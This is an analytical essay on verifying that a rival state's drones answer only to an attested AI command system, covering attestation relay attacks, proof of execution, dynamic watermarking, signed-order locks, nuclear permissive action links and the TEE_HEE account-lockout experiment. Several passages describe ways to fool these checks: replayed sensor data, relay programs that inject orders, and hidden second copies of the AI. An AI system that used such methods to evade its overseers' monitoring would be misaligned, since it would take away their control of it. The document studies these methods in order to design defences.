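Suppose State B's inspectors plug a laptop into a computer in State A's command centre, send it a nonce, and get back a valid attestation report. The report may still come from a different computer. Parno named this the cuckoo attack in *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008). In Parno's version, a user wants to check a computer that contains a trusted chip, but malicious software on the computer forwards the user's nonce to a second machine, which belongs to the attacker. The second machine has a genuine chip and has loaded the right software, so it produces a valid report, which the malicious software passes to the user. The manufacturer's certificate proves that some genuine chip signed the report, but not that the chip is inside the computer in front of the user.

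If each drone had its own trusted chip, State A could use the trick on the drones as well as in the command centre. A drone with altered software would forward State B's challenges to an unaltered drone in a hangar.

A direct cable doesn't prevent this, because the malicious software can intercept messages between the cable and the chip. De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, consider requiring the chip to answer only challenges that arrive through a particular socket. The attacker can get around this by plugging a device into the same socket on the second machine and having it repeat the challenge. They conclude that if one machine can deliver a challenge, another machine with the same equipment can replay it. Their solution uses a person's fingerprint as the challenge, since a fingerprint is hard to copy on the spot.

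Cloud companies have a simpler remedy, in which the owner of a machine vouches for it. In Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* (2026), an organisation signs a certificate for the identifier of every chip it manages, and the verifier rejects reports from any other chip. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, tie the report to a second chip that the data centre certifies. They treat the data centre as a neutral party because it would lose more in reputation than it could gain by cheating. Here the owner is State A, which isn't neutral. The idea could still work if State B's inspectors made the list of approved chips themselves, recording each chip's identifier as technicians installed it, and then sealed the chips in place so that State A couldn't move them.

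The verifier can also check how far away a device is by timing its answers. *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) explains that a distance-bounding protocol uses the response time and the speed of light to calculate how far away the device could be. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so this works only if the device answers very quickly or always takes the same time. According to Parno, the trusted chips of 2008 took half a second or more to identify themselves, long enough for a signal to circle the earth about four times, and the delay varied considerably.

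Fink, Sherman and colleagues, in *Catching the Cuckoo* (2011), tried to overcome the variation by timing many reports as a group. They imagined an attacker who replaces a public terminal, such as a cash machine, with an imposter that forwards challenges to the original. Each run of 200 exchanges with a trusted chip took about 149 seconds, and they calculated that an extra delay of more than 0.8 milliseconds would stand out from the normal variation. To stay under that limit, the imposter would need a link of at least 14.8 gigabits per second. No wireless link of the time was that fast, so the attacker would have needed a cable, which an inspector might notice.

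The experiment supports this figure only weakly. Fink and colleagues timed the chip and the smart card that issues the challenges separately, but never timed the complete exchange. They also based their limit on only the largest cluster of timings. In the sample they print, 351 runs took about 148.800 seconds and 45 took about 148.804, although no attacker was present. The gap between the clusters is five times the limit, and Fink and colleagues expect false alarms. State B could use timing to support other evidence, but shouldn't accuse State A of cheating based on a difference of a few milliseconds.

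### Proving that the drone ran the code

Suppose State B is now confident that it is dealing with the chip inside drone 17. An attestation report describes the software in the drone's memory, but the software may never run, or may stop halfway. Malicious code could also take its place during the flight and restore it before the next check. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019), in *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices*, designed a system to close these gaps, which they later named APEX. It is for the small, cheap processors that read sensors and switch equipment on and off, and it works as follows:

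1. The verifier sends a random challenge and specifies a piece of code.
2. A circuit next to the processor sets a one-bit flag to 1 when that code starts from its first instruction.
3. The circuit resets the flag to 0 if anything interrupts the code, if the code exits early, or if other software changes the code, its output or the challenge.
4. The device computes a cryptographic seal over the code, the output, the challenge and the flag, using a secret key that ordinary software can't read.

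No software on the device can write to the flag. If the seal is valid and the flag is 1, the specified code ran from beginning to end after the challenge arrived and produced the output. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used automated tools to prove that the circuit enforces these rules even when an attacker controls all the other software. State B could therefore send drone 17 an order from the attested system and get proof that the drone's steering code had processed it.

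APEX's ban on interruptions would be a problem in flight, because a drone's processor constantly switches between tasks. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes PEARTS, a system that allows the switching but records it. A monitor in a protected part of the chip logs the time whenever the processor leaves the code under test or returns to it. It also logs any attempt by other software to use that code's memory or equipment, but doesn't block the attempt, since the other software may be running an urgent task. The verifier receives the log with the proof and decides whether the interference matters.

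PEARTS ran alongside an unmodified copy of FreeRTOS, a widely used operating system for small devices. With a single task running, PEARTS made the eight programs that Joia Neto and colleagues tried take 10.6% to 19.8% longer. A drone could probably tolerate that slowdown. The log would also be useful to State B because it would record an attempt by a second program on the same chip to take over the motors during the test.

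Researchers are extending these methods to larger programs, and *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) applies proof of execution to neural networks on small devices. Fleets are harder, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026), which covers small drones, still lists attestation that scales to a whole fleet as a subject for future research.

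A proof of execution covers events only up to the processor's output pin. To demonstrate APEX, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues built a fire alarm whose code turns on a buzzer by writing a 1 to a certain memory address. The proof shows that the code wrote the 1, and it would still be valid if someone had cut the wire and the buzzer never sounded. In a drone, the proof would show that the steering code had sent the right command towards the motors, but not that the motors received it or that no other circuit could drive them. Both systems exclude physical tampering from their guarantees, and State A could tamper with any of the drones because it has them all in its own workshops.

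### Why State B needs its own sensors

State A could not settle the matter just by inviting State B's officers into the command centre. They could watch the attested system issue an order and see 50 dots on a screen move towards the coast, but the screen only displays data that arrives over State A's network.

Such data can mislead operators, as it did at Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, took over the computers controlling the plant's centrifuges and spun the centrifuges so fast that they broke apart. Satchidanandan and Kumar's *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) reports that the worm recorded the plant's sensor readings for 21 seconds before each attack and replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the automatic alarms and the control room staff received normal readings.

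The Iranian operators owned the plant and wanted to know the truth, whereas State B's officers would be guests of the party they suspect, which could take its time preparing the display. State A wouldn't even need a recording. It has published its control rules, and Satchidanandan and Kumar point out that anyone who knows a system's control rules can simulate its response, add made-up noise, and report the result. If the noise has the right statistics, an observer who sees only the reports can't distinguish them from real measurements.

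State B should therefore track the drones with its own radar or cameras. This protects it against false readings but doesn't show who is flying the drones. A second controller could read the published rules, work out what the attested system would order, and fly the drones accordingly.

### A secret signal in the orders

Dynamic watermarking makes the orders impossible to predict. The controller adds a small random signal to each command, and an observer checks whether the signal turns up in the system's behaviour. Satchidanandan and Kumar developed the theory for factories and power grids in which some of the sensors might be lying. They start from a simple model of a system that changes in steps:

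y[t+1] = a y[t] + b u[t] + w[t]

For a drone, y could be its sideways speed and u the steering command. The number a says how much of the speed carries over from one step to the next, and b says how strongly a command changes it. The term w is random disturbance, such as gusts of wind, with an average of zero and a variance of N. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how widely something fluctuates.)

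The command has two parts, u[t] = g[t] + e[t]. The published rules determine g, while e is the secret signal, which the attested system draws at random with an average of zero and a variance of S. State B knows how the drone moved and what g was, so it can calculate the part of the motion that the rules don't explain:

r[t] = y[t+1] − a y[t] − b g[t]

If the drone obeyed, this residual consists of the secret signal and the wind, r[t] = b e[t] + w[t]. Over a long flight it should then pass two tests:

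Test 1: the average of (r[t] − b e[t])² is N

Test 2: the average of r[t]² is b²S + N

In Test 1, State B subtracts the secret signal and checks that only wind is left. In Test 2, it leaves the signal in and checks that the total fluctuation is as large as it should be.

With b = 1, a wind variance of 1 and a signal variance of 0.25, an obedient drone scores 1.00 on Test 1. If a second controller flies the drone along the published route without knowing e, State B subtracts a signal that was never there, which adds fluctuation and raises the score to 1.25. The table gives the expected scores for several cases.

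| What happens | Test 1 (should be 1.00) | Test 2 (should be 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| The drone obeys the attested system | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| A second controller flies the published route | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| It also adds a random signal of its own, with variance 0.25 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| It adds no signal, but steadies the drone so that the wind variance falls to 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The last two rows show why State B needs both tests. A second controller can pass either test alone by making the drone fluctuate more or less, but to pass both it has to match the secret signal. Expanding the square in Test 1 and substituting the value from Test 2 shows that the average of r[t] × e[t] must be bS, so the motion has to contain the signal at full strength.

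State B also has to observe for long enough. When it estimates a variance v from n observations, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is about v√(2/n). To put a dividing line three standard errors above 1.00 and three below 1.25, it needs

3 × (1.00 + 1.25) × √(2/n) = 0.25

This gives n ≈ 1,460, so about 1,500 observations are enough, with the line at 1.11. At ten observations a second, that takes two and a half minutes. A weaker signal disturbs the flight less but takes longer to detect. With a signal variance of 0.05, State B would need about 30,000 observations, or 50 minutes. State B could save time by averaging r[t] × e[t] directly. In the original example, this average is 0.25 for an obedient drone and zero for one that never receives the signal, and State B could tell the two apart equally well with fewer than 200 observations.

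Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if a sensor falsifies its readings and still passes both of their tests indefinitely, the distortion it adds must have an average power of zero. In their setting, the party giving the commands is honest and the sensor is suspect. State B instead trusts its own radar and doubts that the commands reach the drone, so it can use their equations, but the theorem doesn't cover its case.

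The example also assumes that State B knows a, b and the strength of the wind. Real drones don't follow such a simple equation, and their autopilots may smooth out a signal that changes too fast. State B would need some trial flights to fit a better model, and shouldn't take the numbers from State A. Errors in State B's radar measurements would add to the noise and lengthen the test.

### Experiments with moving vehicles

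The closest experiment to what State B needs comes from road safety. A roadside computer may detect on camera that a car is about to hit something, and have a radio link to every car nearby, but have no record of which network address belongs to the car in danger. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars*, had each car add a random signal to its controls and send a copy of the signal from its network address. The roadside computer then searched for the car whose motion contained that signal.

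Ko and colleagues first tried this with two miniature cars on an oval track at Texas A&M University. Ten cameras followed the cars, and the system updated their positions every 50 milliseconds. The signals had a variance of 0.07 for one car and 0.38 for the other. The computer tested all four pairings of a car with an address, and the correct pairings scored lower than the wrong ones on both tests.

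They then tested full-size cars on a runway. A self-driving Lincoln travelled at a target speed of 10 metres per second while its brakes received a random signal of variance 0.05 that changed every 100 milliseconds. A person drove a second car about two metres behind it. A commercial traffic radar measured both speeds, also every 100 milliseconds, and the computer averaged the test scores over the latest 20 measurements. The Lincoln's speed matched the signal better than the other car's did. This was a fairly demanding case because a car following so closely has to speed up and slow down with the one in front.

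These results show that a random signal can survive the mechanics of a real vehicle and that ordinary radar can pick it up. But the tests used two vehicles at a time, and Ko and colleagues give no error rate. Their computer also had an easier task than State B would, because it chose the best match from a list that was sure to contain the right vehicle. State B would have to consider the possibility that none of the drones are obeying the attested system.

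Ko and colleagues also assume that every vehicle is honest. A dishonest vehicle could watch the car next to it, work out a signal that matched that car's movements, and send it from its own address. State A could try something similar by letting another controller fly a drone and inventing a matching signal afterwards. To prevent this, the attested system would have to commit to the signal before the flight. It could put a hash of the signal in the free bytes of its attestation report and reveal the signal after the drone landed.

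### Testing State A's drones

A full test might run as follows. State B picks 50 of the 1,000 drones at random. The attested system draws a different signal for each, commits to all 50 signals, and adds them to its steering orders while State B tracks the drones with its own radar. After the flight, the system reveals the signals and the orders, and State B calculates the scores.

If the drones pass, the attested machine must be connected to the air force, since its secret signal reached their motors. Attestation alone couldn't show this. State A can't have used a different drone in a hangar to respond, because State B saw which ones moved. State B also chose the drones, so State A couldn't have prepared 50 obedient ones in advance. If 100 of the 1,000 ignored the attested system, the chance that a random 50 would include none of them is less than 1%. If only ten did, the chance would be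 about 60%, so a small disobedient group could easily go undetected.

State A might connect the attested machine for the test and disconnect it the next day. State B could ask for the signal to stay on during every flight and watch for it from its own side of the border. But the variance tests take two and a half minutes, in which a drone flying at 50 metres per second would cover more than seven kilometres. The quicker method needs 20 seconds, in which the drone would cover about one kilometre. On a short route to the border, the warning might come too late to help much.

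The test also covers only the function that carries the signal. Steering is easy to vary at random, but State B can't reasonably ask State A to fire missiles at random moments. A drone might therefore take its steering orders from the attested system and its firing orders from someone else. Proof of execution could help if State A allowed the firing code to run with the weapon removed, though it would provide no evidence about anything beyond the output pin.

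Like any test flight, this one can't reveal an officer who doesn't use the radio. Even an officer who used it once might go unnoticed, because both tests use averages, and a single false order in a long flight barely changes an average. State B would notice a sudden turn if it looked at the individual measurements, but only after the drone had turned.

The hidden program in the radio relay, which forwards every order until it sends one of its own, is even harder to catch. It passes on the secret signal with each order, so the drones score 1.00 and 1.25. *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015) retells John Conway's puzzle about a little girl who has to hold her own against a grandmaster at correspondence chess. She plays two grandmasters at once and sends each one's moves to the other. Neither can tell from the moves that she is in between, and, like the relay program, she could send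 a move of her own at any time.

Timing is unlikely to expose the program, because a relay can forward an order far faster than a drone can change direction. The program could still control the drones unless they rejected any order it had altered or invented, and whether they do depends on the keys and locks inside them.

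## Locks that make a weapon accept orders from one source

A drone can reject altered or invented orders if it checks a digital signature on each order before acting. The sender signs the order with a private key, and the drone checks the signature with the matching public key. Nobody can work out the private key from the public one in any practical amount of time.

When the attested system starts, it could generate a pair of keys, keep the private one in its protected memory, and put a hash of the public one in the free bytes of its attestation report. State A would then install the public key in all 1,000 drones. Each order m would carry the drone's number i, a serial number n and a signature s. The drone would obey only if i was its own number and

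V(K, (i, n, m), s) = 1 and n > n₀

Here V is the procedure that checks the signature and returns 1 if it is valid, K is the public key, and n₀ is the serial number of the last order the drone accepted. Checking the serial number keeps the drone from accepting an old order that someone has recorded and sent again.

This lock would shut out the officer with the radio, who can't produce a valid signature. The hidden program in the radio relay could still discard orders, but it could no longer send its own. An enemy who captured a drone would find only the public key, which can't sign anything.

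The lock gives the attested system exclusive control only if three premises are true:

1. No copy of the private key exists outside the attested system.
2. The drones accept no other key.
3. Nothing can make a drone act without passing the signature check.

Attestation can support the first premise directly, because that premise is about the attested machine. The other two are about the drones, so State B has to inspect the drones.

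### Evidence that nobody copied the key

A key is encumbered when software controls it under fixed rules and no person knows it. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, built a cryptocurrency wallet on this principle. Normally, whoever knows the private key of a cryptocurrency address can spend its money and sign any message in its name. In Liquefaction, a program inside attestable hardware generates the key, keeps it secret, and signs only what its rules permit. A function describes the rules:

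Γ(P, m, st) = 1 if party P may have message m signed when the system is in state st, and 0 otherwise

A second function, β, determines who may change Γ. State A would need a Γ that returns 1 only for requests from the published decision-making program, whatever the system's state, and a β that rejects every change. State B could read both functions in the published code, and the attestation report would show that the machine had loaded them. The functions have to be simple because, as Austgen and colleagues note, if the rules can be arbitrary code, no general method can determine whether a change would give two parties conflicting control. Their wallet therefore gives each asset to one party at a time, until a fixed date.

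Liquefaction is useful evidence because it works between people who don't trust each other. One application lets people sell their votes in online organisations whose members vote by signing messages. A buyer will pay only if the seller can't cast a different vote afterwards. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023), in *DAO Decentralization*, had already built what they describe as the first practical scheme of this kind. In Liquefaction, the seller hands over the right to sign votes, the program checks this, and the buyer's payment goes through in a single step. If any part fails, none of it takes effect. The seller resembles State A because both must convince someone that they have given up a power over something they still own.

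Once a person has seen a key, nobody can prove that only the hardware has it, because the person may have kept a copy. State A therefore can't load a key that a general has been storing in a safe. The attested system has to generate a new one. Austgen and colleagues also describe how someone could prove that they know a key and can use it without restriction. Such a proof would refute State A's claim, but an officer with a stolen copy is unlikely to provide one.

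A key can also leave the hardware because the rules allow it. In one demonstration, the company Flashbots issued a digital badge meant only for its employees to an address that Liquefaction controlled. The wallet couldn't sign anything, but it could transfer its key to any other program, including one without restrictions. The researchers later used this to give the key to a Flashbots employee. State A will need some way to move its key, or a broken machine would leave the drones with no controller. State B should check that the key can move only to machines that have attested the same code.

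Liquefaction has a further safeguard against breakdowns. If the system fails to answer a challenge for a set time, such as a week, backup hardware takes over and releases the keys to the people who manage them. This suits people who fear losing their savings, but for State A it would mean that anyone who could shut down the attested system for that long would obtain a key that fires the drones.

Signed orders also need protection against being held back and used later. Austgen and colleagues describe a user who obtains a signature on a transfer of money, sells control of the account, and only then submits the transfer. The program in State A's radio relay could likewise hold back a genuine order to strike and deliver it a week later, when the crisis was over. Liquefaction prevents signed messages from piling up by signing only the message with the next serial number and waiting for proof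 that it has gone through before signing another, so at most one unused message can be in circulation. In tests, each cycle took an average of 49 seconds with the loosest standard of proof and more than 17 minutes with the strictest. A drone could confirm an order by radio much faster, but if an enemy jammed its replies, the attested system couldn't send it another order. State A could also add an expiry time to each order, which would help as long as nobody could tamper with the drone's clock.

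All of this assumes that no one can extract the hardware's secrets. Austgen and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as a chip's timing or power use, although they acknowledge that such hardware has a history of them. For some applications, they suggest splitting the key so that the hardware stores one share and the owner supplies the other when needed. If State B held the second share of State A's key, State A's promise of restraint would be stronger, because an officer who stole the first share could not sign. But State B could also attack and then withhold its share to block retaliation, so State A could no longer credibly threaten to retaliate.

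### Inspecting the part of the drone that fires

State B can't establish the second premise by sending a drone orders signed with the wrong key and watching it reject them, because common signature schemes allow more than 10⁷⁵ keys and State B can try only a few. Inspectors have to read the lock's software to find out which keys the drone accepts, and trace the lock's wiring to test the third premise. Few states would let a rival take a weapon apart to do this.

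Mittelsteadt proposes a way to limit what the inspectors see. A drone has subsystems for navigation, communication, firing and so on, and the owner opens only the ones that matter, which Mittelsteadt calls verification zones. Most subsystems can stay closed. These are quarantine zones, and inspectors assume the worst about them. A checkpoint between the two kinds of zone, which is a short piece of code, determines which instructions may enter a verification zone and from where. The owner can also separate zones physically by not connecting them.

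In Mittelsteadt's example, inspectors want to confirm that a military drone can't use force without a human decision. They open the subsystem that releases the weapons and trace its inputs, while the fuel management system stays closed. The drone passes only if every possible instruction to fire comes from a zone that is open to inspection and contains no AI.

State A needs the same inspection, except that a weapon would now fail if it could take firing orders from a human or from any machine other than the attested system. Signatures make the inspection easier in one respect. Mittelsteadt's inspectors can't approve a weapon that gets its firing instructions from a closed subsystem, but a signed order can safely pass through a secret radio and a secret flight computer, since neither can forge it. State A would have to open only the checkpoint, the release mechanism and whatever connects them.

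This works for firing because a single order is enough. Steering is more complicated. The attested system might order a drone to fly to the coast, but the drone's autopilot would turn that order into a stream of small, unsigned motor commands. Inspectors would have to examine the autopilot's software as well, because it sits between the checkpoint and the motors, and a drone can do damage just by flying into something. State A would probably find it much easier to prove exclusive control of firing than of movement.

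Mittelsteadt expects states to keep the operating system closed and allows checkpoints made of software. That combination would give State B little assurance, because an operating system can usually alter the programs it runs. A separate chip wired directly to the release mechanism would be better, though inspectors might still miss a hidden circuit inside the chip.

Mittelsteadt offers the scheme as a set of possibilities for engineers to develop, and reports no trials. Existing weapons may have subsystems too closely connected to separate, and sending every instruction through one checkpoint could slow the weapon down. Opening part of a weapon to inspectors may also help attackers find its weaknesses. States might refuse for any of these reasons, or because redesigning weapons takes so long. Mittelsteadt compares the task to carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United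 States was still doing more than 20 years after joining.

Nuclear inspectors have sometimes measured a weapon from the outside instead of opening it. Under the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, for example, they measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same externally. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this example and argues that AI has no comparable method for trained experts to independently check a physical measurement against an objective standard. There is also no obvious instrument for counting the keys that a drone accepts.

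The closest thing in Mittelsteadt's proposal is a sensor that picks up the stray electromagnetic radiation of a working computer. After an inspection, the sensor would learn the drone's normal patterns and report any new ones. Mittelsteadt cites research in which a nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming also change the patterns and could cause false alarms. The sensor also detects only changes, so if the lock already accepted a second key during the inspection, the sensor would learn that behaviour as normal. Mittelsteadt's other suggestion, to record a hash of the inspected code and compare it at later visits, has the same limitation.

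### Permissive action links

Armies have used locked weapons since the 1960s. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon inoperable until someone enters the right code. The United States developed PALs mainly for weapons stationed in Europe, some of them with allied forces. According to the National Security Archive, a research organisation at George Washington University, President John F. Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy were so worried about these weapons that they stopped sending more until plans for the locks were under way. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) identifies allies as the original concern, though the locks were also meant to stop others, including enemies, terrorists and rogue American troops.

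Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962). The attached advice from Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, lists four possible purposes for a lock, each technically harder to achieve than the one before:

1. Stopping a single psychotic individual.
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in battle.
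4. Making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing measures already achieved the first purpose at least in part, and that the proposed locks would add further protection and would certainly deter unauthorised use by troops. The review did not cover the legal and political requirements. Wiesner believed that fully achieving the last purpose would require further research, including work on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock.

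That last purpose is closest to what State B needs. A government that wants to misuse its own drones doesn't have to seize them, and it could replace the locked controller with another.

PALs also differ from State A's lock in whom they reassure. The United States chose the codes and decided who would hold them. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the codes. In an emergency, he said, a higher headquarters could release them to the American custodian with each unit, which would restore the control arrangements that existed before the locks. A Soviet inspector could not have learned anything about who knew the code by examining the lock.

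A lock can be installed without being seriously used. Bellovin reports that the launch code for American strategic missiles was once 00000000. The code belonged to a safeguard called a use control system. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) corrects an account that had confused this system with a permissive action link (PAL). The difference between the two hardly matters to a rival, because a lock with a well-known code looks the same from the outside as a lock with a secret one.

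In 1971, the United States offered PAL technology to the Soviet Union. The Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people", and divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. The offer made sense because both countries would be safer if no rogue officer could launch a weapon, but PALs would not have assured either country that the other's leaders couldn't launch one.

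PALs do hold some lessons for the second and third premises. They accept several kinds of code, including codes that test the lock and codes that change its keys. Inspectors of State A's drones would therefore need to know about every command the lock accepts, especially any that changes its keys. Fitting locks to every weapon can also take a long time. Wiesner estimated in his memo that the programme Kennedy chose would be complete by August 1964, but according to Bellovin some American nuclear weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no locks in 1974.

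Bellovin advises designers to find the "One True Mandatory Path" and block it. A nuclear weapon has such a path because it works only if a precise sequence of internal events takes place, and designers can build the lock into that sequence. A drone's motors, however, turn whenever they receive the right current, which a competent engineer can supply from other electronics, so a lock on a drone protects less of what makes the weapon work.

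### The TEE_HEE experiment

In October 2024, a program called TEE_HEE took control of the X (formerly Twitter) account it posted from and produced evidence that its makers had lost access. The AI company Nous Research described the experiment, which its staff built with members of Flashbots and a project called Teleport. *truth of AI Agent*, a blog post by Phala, which sells secure computing, dates the launch to 29 October.

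The makers wanted people to be able to verify that an AI system was really running an account. As long as the developer knows the password, followers can't tell whether a human is writing the posts, and they can't check a promise to forget the password. Similarly, State B can't tell whether the officer is giving orders by radio, and it can't check a promise not to.

A promotional stunt earlier that month had achieved part of this. A member of an online community posted through the account of a digital collectible named Bobu. As *Using TEEs for Social* (2024) explains, X's permission would have allowed any number of posts, but the attested code that held it allowed only one. But that code didn't control the account itself. *TEE-enabled Social Games* mentions that users could withdraw their consent at any time from X's settings page.

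TEE_HEE went further by taking over the account's main credentials. It ran in an enclave, the protected part of a computer that attestation covers, and operated a web browser from there. The takeover went as follows:

1. The makers gave the program the address and password of an email account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options, generated a new password, and changed the old one.
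2. It logged in to X, changed that password to another one it had generated, and linked the X account to the email account it now controlled.
3. It removed any linked phone number and connected apps, and ended every other session in which someone was logged in.
4. It obtained a token from X that let it post through X's ordinary interface for software, which it did every 30 minutes.

Right after the password reset, the enclave produced an attestation report containing the account's name. The published code could create such a report only after the takeover, so anyone who checked the code and the report could conclude that the makers were locked out.

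Each of the three premises of a signing lock has a counterpart here. The enclave generated the new password and never revealed it, which attestation could show. The other two premises depended on X. Its servers no longer accepted the old password, which the makers still knew, and nobody could post without going through those servers.

The makers programmed the enclave to release the account's credentials to them after seven days, so that they could recover the account or give it to a new AI. The period T in the definition of exclusive control was therefore one week. They also had a stop path, since they could stop the program at any moment by unplugging the only machine it ran on.

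The AI model that wrote the posts ran outside the enclave. TEE_HEE sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to AI models, and its makers said they trusted OpenRouter to do this faithfully. Someone at OpenRouter could have replaced the model's text with their own, and the enclave would have posted it. If State A ran its AI model outside the attested machine, whoever controlled the model could likewise direct the drones, and every order would carry a valid signature.

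X could delete the account's posts, suspend the account, or give someone else access to it. The email provider could probably have got in too, by intercepting a password reset email for X. The attestation report covered neither company.

Other developers have since built agents on the same pattern. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying such agents. One had built an agent that ran entirely in secure hardware, with email and X accounts that its developer couldn't access. This developer also provided a system for managing keys and updates, which could be controlled by one keyholder, several acting together, or an organisation's votes. State B would count anyone who could approve an update as a controller for software changes. Hu and colleagues also warn that sealing an agent against interference may increase the harm from its mistakes,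 particularly if it has no kill switch, which would give State A a reason to keep an emergency stop.

### Why a drone is harder than an account

Most ways into an X account have an equivalent in a drone.

| Route into the account | What happened to it | Equivalent in a drone |
|---|---|---|
| The old password | X stopped accepting it | A key from an earlier command system |
| A recovery phone number | The program removed it | A command that loads new keys |
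| Sessions already logged in | The program ended them | Signed orders that someone has saved |
| Connected apps | The program removed them | Maintenance tools that can steer or fire |
| X's own access | It remained | The access of State A's engineers |

TEE_HEE could close the first four routes because X lists an account's linked apps, contact details and active sessions on a settings page, and the program worked through that page. State A could publish a similar list for its drones, but State B could not be sure the list was complete. A drone may have a test socket that its designers forgot about, or a second receiver that State A chose not to mention.

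X was also a third party that ran the account, enforced the password change, and had no evident reason to help the makers deceive their followers. The enclave could confirm that it was dealing with the real X, because browsers check the certificates of the websites they visit. With the drones, State A is in the position of both the makers and X. If an attested system sent one of these drones a command to delete its old keys, a program written by State A would send back the confirmation.

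The experiment was also an easy one to pass. The people who set it up had designed the lockout and wanted it to succeed, and little was at stake if it failed. A state that expected to gain from a surprise attack would put far more effort into keeping a way to bypass the lockout.

The two states could try to give X's role to a third party. A manufacturer that both trusted could make the checkpoint chips, and inspectors from State B could load the public key, confirm that the chip had no command for adding another, and seal it inside the drone. State B would then have good evidence that the chip accepted only one key. But State A would still supply the wires, motors and release mechanism beyond the chip, and the inspectors would have to show that each of these responds to the chip alone. Aarne and Petrie leave open how to check such an installation without learning too much about the weapon,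 and that question applies to each of those parts.

Even a perfect lock affects only the drones that contain it, and undeclared drones could accept a different key.

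## Parallel command systems and undeclared forces

State A could keep forces outside the attested system by using undeclared drones or an undisclosed second command system that can direct the 1,000 declared drones. Both are parallel systems, but State B would have to look for them in different places. The second command system would have to get its orders past the declared drones' locks, so inspectors may find evidence of it inside those drones. To use undeclared drones, State A would have to build, store and test them without anyone noticing.

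| What it needs | Second system for declared drones | Undeclared drones | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | One spare machine | One spare machine | Very little |
| Keys | A copy of the existing key, or a second key in each drone | Any key | Changes inside the drones |
| Radio links | Possibly the declared network | Possibly the declared network | New antennas, or signals during use |
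| Staff | A few technicians | Builders, mechanics and guards | Someone who talks |
| Exercises | Few, if it runs the same AI | Test flights | Flights and radio traffic |
| Weapons | None | Factories, parts and hangars | Buildings, deliveries and purchases |

A conventional second command would need officers who practise together, and State B might overhear them. A second copy of the attested AI would avoid most of this practice and the risk that comes with it. State A could copy its own published program, change the rule about the border, and load it on another machine. State A would hardly need to rehearse with the copy, because every declared exercise would also show how the copy was likely to perform. The copy could stay switched off until State A wanted to use it.

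### What chip accounting could catch

State B might try to find the second machine by tracking State A's AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides this kind of work into checking that known data centres do only what their owners report and checking that no hidden ones exist. It describes six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. But it deliberately covers only activities that occupy thousands of chips for several months.

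That scale suits the training of a large new model, so State B would have some chance of noticing if State A trained a secret military AI from scratch. But a copy of a finished model needs no training, and small changes to it are cheap. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) puts the cost of creating the largest models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Modifying an existing open model and running it on a small scale can cost only thousands.

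*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends following chips through the supply chain, because secret data centres may be hard to detect. Inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre, and cameras would show whether any left. Suppose State A owns 100,000 AI chips and the attested system runs on 16 of them. Even if inspectors accounted for 99.9% of the chips, the missing 100 could run six copies of the system.

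According to the survey, monitoring every running copy of a model is difficult. Its most promising suggestion is to stop the weights from leaving a closely watched data centre, but State A has published its weights. Another method would restrict the flow of data in and out of groups of, for instance, 128 chips so that they can't take part in a large training run. The restriction deliberately leaves enough capacity to run finished models, so a second copy of the attested AI would work normally.

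Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies may be more useful here, because their ability to detect a hidden system doesn't depend on how many chips it uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. A secret training project might involve hundreds of people, whereas three or four trusted technicians could install a second copy of the AI.

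### Looking for altered drones

Even if State B never finds the second machine, it may find whatever lets the drones obey that machine. If the attested system's private key has never left its protected memory, State A has to put a second key or a second receiver in the drones for the second machine to command them.

Suppose State A has fitted a second receiver to 50 of its 1,000 drones, and State B picks 60 drones at random and takes them apart. Every altered drone has to fall among the 940 that State B didn't pick for State A to escape. The probability of that is

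(940/1000) × (939/999) × … × (891/951) ≈ 0.04

The product has one factor for each of the 50 altered drones. If an inspection always reveals a second receiver, State B therefore has about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Suppose an inspection of an altered drone finds the receiver only 30% of the time. Each inspection of a randomly chosen drone then has a 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.018 chance of finding a receiver, so the chance that 50 inspections find none is roughly (1 − 0.018)⁵⁰, or 40%. State B would have to inspect about 190 drones to get back to a 95% chance of finding at least one.

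| Altered drones | Chance of finding one if inspection always works | If it works three times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 60% |
| 10 | 46% | 17% |
| 1 | 6% | 1.8% |

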